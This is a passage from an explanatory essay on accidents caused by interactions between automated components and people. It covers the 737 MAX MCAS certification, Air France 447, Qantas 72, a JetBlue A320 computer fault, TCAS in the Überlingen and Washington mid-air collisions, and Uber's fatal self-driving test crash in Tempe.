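Under the original limit, MCAS stopped by itself within three seconds, so a pilot who took longer than that to react had no more movement to undo. Under the new limit, a pilot who took nine seconds to react had to undo three times as much movement as one who took three.

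The grade also determined how closely Boeing examined the design. For a "major" condition, Boeing did not have to produce a fault tree, which traces the combinations of faults that could cause the condition, or list the effects of each possible fault in each part. KNKT believes these analyses would have exposed the dependence on one sensor. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the new limit but did not update all the safety documents, so the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

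KNKT put the sensor's failure rate at about one per million hours, based on a single failure in a fleet that had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft. That rate is acceptable for a "major" condition but is ten times the limit for a "hazardous" one. Older 737s had 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly caused by these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, which is roughly the limit for a hazardous condition. So even if Boeing had classified the condition as hazardous, the failure rate alone might not have ruled out using a single sensor. A catastrophic classification would have ruled it out, because that grade does not allow a single failure to cause the condition.

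### What the crews were told

Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS. Starting in March 2016, when it decided to raise MCAS's limit, Boeing proposed leaving the system out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences between the NG and the MAX, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures would cover any fault.

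It was hard to recognise that the runaway stabiliser procedure applied. A runaway stabiliser normally moves without stopping, whereas MCAS stopped, responded to the trim switches, and started again five seconds later. The noise of the stick shaker may also have hidden the sound of the trim wheel turning. KNKT believes that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of diagnosing the problem.

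The pilots also lacked an alert that should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's requirements called for it on every MAX, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Unlike MCAS, the display software did not meet its specification. A working alert could have directed engineers to the faulty sensor the night before the crash. Once the flight was under way, the alert might not have saved it, because its procedure required no action from the pilots.

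### Was only one assumption wrong?

Two senior Boeing engineers defended the 737 MAX's design process to congressional investigators. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief product engineer, said the overall design effort was correct and only an assumption behind it had proved wrong. Keith Leverkuhn, who managed the MAX programme, said Boeing had used the industry standard for how pilots react to such a failure. Thomas (2020), in *Boeing's 737 MAX design philosophy was right say top engineers*, relays these remarks from press coverage of the interviews.

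KNKT confirms that both the FAA and Boeing used these assumptions about pilots' responses as industry standards. The assumptions led to the "major" grade, which made a second sensor unnecessary on paper. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim each one away.

On the Lion Air aircraft's last two flights, the pilots pulled on the column within about three seconds, much as Boeing had expected, but they did not consistently trim away the remaining force. Boeing was therefore wrong about what pilots would do after their first reaction. A simulation with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms could have shown this, and Boeing had reason to try one, given the 25 earlier stick-shaker activations.

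An internal complaint by a Boeing flight-deck engineer, which the Senate Commerce Committee has published, suggests that the assumption about pilots was not the only problem. The engineer had worked on preventing accidents in which crews lose control. An industry team had identified undetected false sensor data as a factor in 5 of the 18 accidents and incidents it studied. One was the crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 at Amsterdam, where a single faulty altimeter caused the automatic throttle to reduce power while the aircraft was still in the air. While Boeing was developing MCAS, it was also designing a steep-bank warning that compares two sources and stays silent if they disagree. Boeing thus knew how to protect a function against a bad sensor but did not protect MCAS, which moved the tail, in this way.

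The complaint is one employee's account, written after the crashes. The engineer's group had not discussed the details of MCAS. The engineer also argued for "synthetic airspeed", a calculated backup for the speed sensors. Boeing rejected this backup because of its cost and effect on training. The engineer accepts that nobody can be certain it would have prevented the accidents.

JATR found that Boeing had followed the rules for changing an existing aircraft type. Those rules handled separate changes well, but did not require anyone to examine how all the changes interacted across the aircraft. In the team's view, following every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe, and designers should remove hazards where they can instead of relying on pilots to deal with them. Boeing's engineers are right that the process was the accepted one, but wrong that it was sound, because it let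 Boeing use an untested belief about pilots to decide how carefully to examine everything else.

Boeing's redesign also suggests that the problem went beyond the pilots' reactions. Boeing said after the Indonesian report that MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. These changes would make the aircraft safer even if the estimate of the pilots' reactions were still wrong.

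### Air France 447

Comparing several sensors does not help if they all fail together. Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, had three airspeed probes. Ice crystals blocked them at about 35,000 feet. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot switched off, as designed. The flight controls also changed to a mode with fewer protections against a stall.

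The pilots now had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speed readings. The one at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning required a valid angle-of-attack reading, and the designers had programmed the computers to reject these readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, because such readings are normally unreliable at low speed.

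This rule gave the pilots misleading feedback. When they lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. When they raised the nose, it stopped. The speed probes were working again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off.

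The accident would not have happened without the crew's mistakes, and other crews had recovered from similar losses of airspeed data. But the autopilot and the warning both worked as designed. Nobody had designed the warning for an aircraft flying so slowly and steeply that its instruments appeared invalid. The accident also shows a limit of the remedy for MCAS, because a program that switches off when its sensors disagree still leaves the pilots to deal with the cause of the disagreement.

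### Qantas 72

The A330 flying Qantas 72 from Singapore to Perth had three independent air data units and a filter to reject false values. On 7 October 2008, as the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet, one unit began to send brief, false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The other two were working normally.

The flight computers compared the three values. When one suddenly differed from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current measurements. This removed single spikes, but if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as a valid measurement. They then calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down sharply. This happened twice in a few minutes and injured more than 100 people, many of whom hit the ceiling, but the crew landed safely.

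The air data unit violated its specification, and the filter worked as its designers had specified. They had not considered repeated spikes at that interval. Unlike MCAS, the filter had three sources to compare, so a reviewer who only counted sensors would have approved the design. To find the flaw, engineers had to consider what a faulty unit might send over time. Investigators never established why the unit failed. They considered a cosmic ray striking its electronics, but the evidence was too weak to confirm it.

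### The A320 elevator computer

Radiation is also suspected in a more recent case, in which a component itself may have been at fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The preliminary notice in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's accident investigation office, the BEA, says the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It adds that the dive "likely" happened while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

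The crew diverted to Tampa. The aircraft had lost about 100 feet in smooth air and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, as summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) wrongly reported that nobody was injured. The airline replaced the computer known as ELAC 2 and returned the aircraft to service, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

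In November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need (quoted in AirInsight, 2025). European regulators issued an emergency directive the same day. Most of the affected aircraft needed only a quick software update, but about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware, according to Fortune.

If Airbus is right, this was probably a component failure, since a flight computer has to keep its data intact at cruising altitude. But if Airbus had required protection only against weaker radiation, the computer met its specification and the requirement was at fault. In either case, the autopilot limited the consequences by stopping the dive within seconds.

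The NTSB, which leads the investigation, released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, but preliminary reports set out facts and do not determine a probable cause. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, which covered the fleet action, described the computer as only a "possible factor". Until the board publishes a probable cause, the radiation explanation is based on the manufacturer's own analysis.

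### What investigations can and cannot show

In most of these cases, a part that broke its specification, or may have done, supplied false data to one that met its own.

| Case | Part | Its behaviour against its specification | What the system lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Angle-of-attack sensor | Broke it on Lion Air 610 by reading 21 degrees too high | A comparison with the other sensor |
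| 737 MAX | MCAS | Apparently met it | A limit on repeated activation, and pilots who knew that MCAS existed |
| 737 MAX | Sensor disagreement alert | Broke it by appearing only with an optional display | A check that found the mistake before delivery |
| Air France 447 | Speed probes | Iced up in conditions more severe than those used to certify them | A speed source that ice could not block |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot and stall warning | Met it | A warning that continued throughout the stall |
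| Qantas 72 | Air data unit | Broke it by sending false spikes | A way to shut out a faulty unit at once |
| Qantas 72 | Filter in the flight computers | Met it | Protection against repeated spikes |
| JetBlue A320 | Elevator and aileron computer | Probably broke it, if Airbus is right | Protection of its data against strong radiation |

Investigators can establish a mechanism like this in great detail. The Lion Air recorders logged each movement of the stabiliser and the force on the column, and ground tests can reproduce the sensor's error. One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a mechanism is possible.

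The same evidence is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Three MAX flights are known to have encountered a false angle-of-attack reading with MCAS active, and two of them crashed, but three flights are too few to usefully estimate the danger to the next one. Famous crashes are also a poor guide to the share of accidents that are system accidents, because an accident with a surprising mechanism attracts more attention than one in which a worn part broke. JATR's cover letter to the FAA puts the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, but that figure does not separate accidents by mechanism.

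Flights that end safely are often missing from the evidence. The Lion Air flight from Denpasar met the legal definition of a serious incident, which KNKT should have investigated. The airline's duty manager did not learn this from the captain's incomplete report, and the safety department had not processed the report when the aircraft took off again the next morning.

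## Mid-air collisions and collision avoidance systems

In the Lion Air and Qantas cases, a faulty part sent false data to a part that met its specification. The mid-air collisions over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 and over Washington in 2025 were different because the collision avoidance computers on board issued the warnings their designers had specified. The two accidents killed 138 people.

Both aircraft that collided over Überlingen and the airliner in the Washington collision carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is conventional automation that follows rules engineers wrote by hand. Its successor family, ACAS X, selects its advice from computed tables, which researchers have compressed into neural networks.

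### How TCAS works

The FAA ordered large airliners to carry TCAS in 1989, three years after a DC-9 and a small Piper collided near Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. By then the NTSB had been asking for such a device for two decades, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the Washington accident. Europe required TCAS on aircraft with more than 30 seats from 2000, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report on Überlingen by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

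TCAS works independently of ground controllers but relies on transponders, the radios aircraft use to answer radar. It sends a query on 1030 megahertz, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply on 1090 megahertz. The delay before a reply gives the distance, since a radio signal takes about 12 millionths of a second to travel one nautical mile and back. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply normally includes the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

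The computer then estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

The two aircraft's paths crossed at right angles over Überlingen. At their planned speeds of roughly 460 and 470 knots, they closed on each other at about 660 knots, the square root of 460² + 470². When they were 6.6 nautical miles apart, they were 36 seconds from colliding.

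A warning threshold in seconds gives pilots the same time to react to a fast jet as to a slow propeller aircraft. It works badly when two aircraft drift together slowly, because the estimated time to closest approach stays long even when they are dangerously close. TCAS therefore also warns pilots when the distance between them falls below a minimum.

The warnings come in two stages. In a traffic advisory, the cockpit loudspeaker announces "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol changes colour and shape on the display. This helps the pilots find the other aircraft but does not include an instruction. If the aircraft keep converging, a resolution advisory follows. A US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, lists how long before the closest approach it comes:

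| Altitude | Seconds before closest approach |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet | 15 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 20 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 25 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 30 |
| Above 20,000 feet | 35 |

TCAS compares climbing with descending and picks the one that should leave more vertical distance between the aircraft. If both aircraft have TCAS, the computers exchange their choices by transponder, so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS never tells a crew to turn, because its bearing measurements are too imprecise to show which way the other aircraft is heading. It can later strengthen an advisory ("increase climb"), weaken it or reverse it.

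TCAS gives less help near the ground. A descending aircraft receives no resolution advisories below 900 feet, and a climbing one receives none below 1,100 feet. The spoken part of the traffic advisory stops below 400 feet in a descent and 600 feet in a climb. The designers set these limits because aircraft waiting to take off used to trigger nuisance resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would make lower limits possible, but the NTSB notes that nobody ever adjusted them.

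### The 2001 near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo and a Japan Airlines DC-10 on its way to Narita approached each other at about 37,000 feet. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number, so the 747's captain began to descend. TCAS then issued "climb" to the 747 and "descend" to the DC-10.

The DC-10's crew followed TCAS, and the 747's captain kept following the controller's instructions, so both aircraft descended. The trainee's supervisor intervened but used a flight number that belonged to neither aircraft. At the last moment the 747's captain pushed the nose down sharply, and the aircraft missed each other by about 135 metres. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747.

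Japanese investigators attributed the near miss to the controllers' mistakes and to the captain's decision to keep descending against the TCAS advisory. They asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to make clear that pilots should follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They published their report in July 2002, after the same kind of conflict had contributed to a collision over Germany.

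### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, under the control of one controller in Zurich. The BFU reconstructed the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders, the computers' stored data and the radio recordings.

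| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller: descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the crew begins to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear | |
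| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half when the "climb" advisory came. The copilot, who was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official duty on that flight, pointed it out. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back on the column 30 seconds before the collision, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left.

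All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed only that source. The controller had not told the Boeing to leave 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided.

| | Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Tupolev follows the controller and descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing follows TCAS and descends** | They move apart | They collide |
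| **Boeing stays level, as the controller expected** | The Tupolev passes above | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

The controller's instruction was still late. The BFU found that by the time he gave it, he could no longer ensure the prescribed separation, which is much larger than the distance between aircraft in a near miss.

A clear rule on whether to obey TCAS or the controller would have kept the two crews' manoeuvres compatible, but aviation did not have one. The BFU described the regulations and instructions of ICAO, national authorities, manufacturers and airlines as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It listed this poor integration of TCAS into aviation as a cause of the accident, alongside the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it instead of TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had all had TCAS training, but none had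 practised using it in simulator exercises that reproduce a whole flight with its distractions.

### The control centre in Zurich

The Zurich control centre had lost several of its safeguards that night. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest in a lounge at about 21:15 UTC, some 20 minutes before the collision. Management had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller had to do the work of a radar controller, a planner and a supervisor. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen on a different radio frequency, which meant moving between two workstations.

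Technicians were changing the control system at the same time. Their work disabled the visual part of the alert that warns controllers of a developing conflict. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also unavailable. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich. They did not warn the aircraft by radio, because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

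The BFU therefore lists the management of the Swiss air navigation company among the causes. A second controller at the desk could have noticed the conflict minutes earlier, when a small change of altitude would have resolved it before TCAS was needed.

### Did TCAS work?

TCAS issued its resolution advisories 36 seconds before the collision, close to the 35 seconds listed for that altitude. It told one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the BFU did not list a TCAS malfunction among the causes of the accident. In this sense TCAS worked, and the accident resulted from failures in the arrangements around it.

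However, engineers later changed the logic. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory during an encounter, but sometimes did not when it should have. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the later software, explains that this happened when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. That can happen in a vertical chase, where one crew disregards its advisory and climbs or descends in the same direction as the other aircraft, as the Tupolev's crew did. According to the FAA's TCAS booklet, version 7.1 improves the reversal logic for such cases.

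A reversal over Überlingen would have changed the Boeing's advisory to "climb" and the Tupolev's to "descend", which the Tupolev was already doing. Suppose that it had come 22 seconds before the collision, in place of "increase descent", and that the Boeing's crew had needed 10 seconds to stop descending and establish a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. Suppose also that the aircraft were still at about the same height at that point. The Tupolev was descending at about 1,800 feet a minute, so in the remaining 12 seconds they would have moved apart by:

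12 × (1,500 + 1,800) ÷ 60 = 660 feet

This idealised calculation shows that there was enough time for a different advisory to matter, but it does not establish when the newer software would have ordered the reversal.

Reversals also carry a risk. The Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled back on the column 30 seconds before the collision. If he had gone on to climb just as a reversal sent the Boeing upwards, the reversal could have created the conflict it was supposed to remove. The designers therefore had reason to make reversals hard to trigger, but they set the conditions too strictly for a crew that kept going the wrong way.

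TCAS thus met its specification, but the specification dealt poorly with cases where one crew does not follow its advisory. Such a case was foreseeable, since it had already happened in the near miss over Japan. More reliable hardware would not have helped, because the computers had the information they needed and applied their rules to it correctly.

Aviation changed both the software and the rules for pilots. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the position of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that resolution advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident, says that ICAO now agrees and that pilots trained in the United States had always followed TCAS over the controller.

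### How often pilots follow the advice

The new rule helps only if pilots follow it. In a 2007 paper, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared resolution advisories near Boston with how the aircraft that received them moved. Pilots responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes in only 13 percent of cases. In 63 percent they moved in the right direction but later or more gently, and in 24 percent they moved in the opposite direction.

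Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need the advisory. The NTSB explains that TCAS often issues resolution advisories when pilots are keeping clear of each other by eye, because its logic does not account for the smaller distances that are normal in those cases. Pilots and controllers often regard these as nuisance alerts. The Boston figures come from one busy area and do not separate harmless encounters from dangerous ones, so they cannot show how many crews would disobey an advisory in a real emergency.

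Other wrong responses came from the wording of the advisories. Monitoring in Europe found many cases in which pilots heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster, although the advisory required them to reduce their vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". The component had worked as specified when it issued the earlier phrase.

Nobody can count the collisions that TCAS has prevented, so engineers estimate its benefit by simulating many encounters with and without it. They express the result as a risk ratio:

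risk ratio = risk of collision with TCAS ÷ risk of collision without TCAS

European safety studies estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk by about 75 percent when the other aircraft has only a transponder and by about 95 percent when both aircraft have TCAS. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) cites FAA figures that put about 25,000 units in service by 2011. However, the risk estimates depend on how the simulated pilots respond.

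A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the risk ratio is 0.05 for crews who follow the advisory, 1 for crews who ignore it, and 2 for crews who move in the wrong direction. If 80 percent follow it, 15 percent ignore it and 5 percent do the opposite, the overall ratio is:

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29

A computer five times better, with a ratio of 0.01 for crews who comply, would reduce the total only to about 0.26. Halving both kinds of disobedience with the existing computer would reduce it to 0.17. These shares are invented, but with any similar shares, most of the remaining risk comes from the pilots' response. Better logic can still help indirectly by issuing fewer alerts, which pilots may then take more seriously. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, improved safety by 20 percent over TCAS and issued 65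 percent fewer alerts.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

The crew of American Airlines flight 5342 received no resolution advisory before their CRJ700 regional jet collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter on the evening of 29 January 2025. The jet was approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport from the south with 64 people on board. The helicopter, with a crew of three, was flying south along the Potomac to test one pilot's skills with night vision goggles.

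The helicopter was on Route 4, a published path along the river's east bank that passed close to the approach to runway 33. The jet had been heading for runway 1, but the tower controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead, to leave more room for departures from runway 1. The captain reluctantly accepted.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes pilots responsible for keeping clear by eye. The controller agreed. He had also said that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording. The NTSB concluded that the crew did not know the jet was changing runways and asked for visual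 separation without positively identifying it.

Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it. A helicopter pilot pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind". The helicopter's instructor pilot again said he could see the aircraft and asked for visual separation. The jet and the helicopter used different radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other talking to the tower. They collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people died.

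The jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were roughly one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. At that distance and speed, the calculated time to closest approach was 18 seconds. TCAS issued no resolution advisory because the jet was at 448 feet, less than half the height below which the system stops issuing them. The jet's pilots did not discuss the alert, and they did not detect the helicopter until about a second before impact.

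The NTSB found that TCAS had operated as designed. It listed the design of the airspace first in its probable cause: the FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route, had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk, and had relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The board also named the helicopter crew's failure to maintain visual separation, the tower's high workload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. It listed the limits of the two aircraft's warning systems only as a contributing factor.

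Controllers at the airport knew the route was a problem, and in 2013 they formed a working group on helicopter traffic that proposed ways to reduce the collision risk. The FAA could not produce records of the annual reviews that its own rules required. The helicopter chart did not show the paths of arriving airliners, and the airliners' charts did not show the helicopter routes. FAA staff testified that the routes were not designed to keep helicopters apart from airliners, but most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below the published altitude would keep them apart.

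### What the device did not cover

The helicopter should have been no higher than 200 feet on this part of the river, so any airliner that came close to it while landing would be far below 900 feet, the height below which TCAS gives no instructions. The FAA had in effect allowed airliners and helicopters to cross regularly in a zone where the airliners' last automatic protection was a spoken "traffic" alert, which TCAS does not give below 400 feet. Each decision had a reason at the time, but nobody responsible for the route had to check it against the limits of TCAS.

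The helicopter had no TCAS either, so even above the height limit, only the jet's crew would have received an avoidance instruction. TCAS also could not have shown which way the helicopter was moving, because it displays other aircraft as symmetrical symbols.

The NTSB estimated what warnings newer equipment would have provided. Much of that equipment depends on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity. The FAA requires aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast this information (ADS-B Out) but not to carry the equipment that receives and displays it (ADS-B In). The table lists the actual and simulated warnings in order.

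| Warning | Seconds before the collision | Status on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken alert from ADS-B In on the jet | 59 | Simulated. No approved product existed for the CRJ700 |
| Alert on the helicopter crew's tablets | 48 | Simulated. The crew could not have heard it through their helmets |
| Traffic advisory from ACAS Xa on the jet | About 28 | Simulated. No airline was using ACAS Xa |
| Conflict alert in the tower | 26 | Happened |
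| Traffic advisory from TCAS on the jet | About 20 | Happened |

Equipment alone is not enough to prevent a collision. The helicopter's crew had tablets with an app that could display ADS-B traffic, and data from one tablet indicate that it was connected to a receiver. But Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive audio from the tablets.

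The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out because its transponder was installed with the wrong settings. The NTSB does not count this as a cause, since the jet had no ADS-B In to receive the broadcast. Ground radar was tracking the helicopter and could have relayed its position to an aircraft with ADS-B In.

An alert 59 seconds before the collision would have given the jet's pilots three times as much warning as TCAS did. It would also have included the helicopter's position, so they could have looked in the right direction at once. The simulations show when an alert would have sounded, but what the pilots would have done with it is a matter of judgement. They were making a demanding turn to land at night. The FAA advises pilots not to use ADS-B In displays to avoid collisions or to depart from a controller's clearance, and ADS-B In issues no resolution advisories.

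The NTSB has stronger evidence for lowering the height limit for resolution advisories. When it simulated the accident with ACAS Xa and a lower limit, the jet's crew received an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90 percent. But the simulation covered only one encounter. Across all landings, a lower limit might also produce unnecessary instructions close to the ground, where sudden manoeuvres are hazardous and many crossings with helicopters are routine. The board therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits and require them only if they prove safe.

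### The dispute over the recommendations

The FAA dealt with the crossing quickly. In March 2025 it removed the part of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts and restricted the use of runway 33 during the remaining helicopter flights. The NTSB judged that these changes went beyond its urgent recommendations. They removed the hazard at that airport without relying on any pilot or computer, but they did not address similar crossings that may exist at other airports.

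The broader recommendations have been more contentious. The NTSB's final report made 50, 33 of them to the FAA, including one to require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out. In September 2026 the board called 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). The reply on ADS-B In was among them because the FAA had not said whether it would pursue such a rule. By then the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, begun reviews in six more, and issued a directive intended to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

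Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, based her case for ADS-B In on simulated warnings of 59 and 48 seconds. Those figures support the claim that both crews could have known about each other much earlier, but they do not show that a display would have prevented the collision. The helicopter crew did not hear their tablet, which is a reason for the board's demand that the alerts be audible to the crew.

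In November 2026 the National Academies published a study that Congress had requested. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the study committee recommended giving priority to existing traffic alerts for small private aircraft, while developing more capable collision avoidance systems for helicopters and larger airplanes. The committee also urged Congress not to authorise additional flights at the airport until the FAA has assessed its safety and capacity and published the results.

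The committee found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety data to identify new hazards or check whether its corrections worked. The Army's preflight risk assessment for the helicopter had not explicitly listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. When the study appeared, lawmakers were still negotiating a bill to require ADS-B In.

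## Machine learning in road vehicles and clinics

Self-driving cars and programs that read medical images depend on learned components, unlike the computers in the aviation accidents. Learned components make ordinary mistakes more often than certified flight computers do, so investigators first have to establish how well the component did its own task and then ask what the system did with its output.

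### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving at about 45 miles an hour, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), none of these sensors reported a fault, and they detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

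| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
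| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The classifications probably came from trained networks, since the NTSB notes that developers of such systems rely on machine learning. They were poor, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. To avoid her, the car only needed to predict that something was moving into its lane, whatever the label, but Uber's design made this very difficult. Each time the label changed, the program discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or, once a label had lasted for a moment, travel along the lane like ordinary traffic.

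The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Once the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a second set of design rules applied. Avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set. In such emergencies the system withheld braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

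A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. If it had braked at the 7-metre limit at once, its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 miles an hour

But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour even without the one-second delay. Uber later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as quickly.

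Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the car's brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard model either stopped in time or slowed greatly. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of their radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands had priority, so that both could run at once.

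The last safeguard was the operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave the second person's task of recording unusual events to the operator, who did it on a tablet. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

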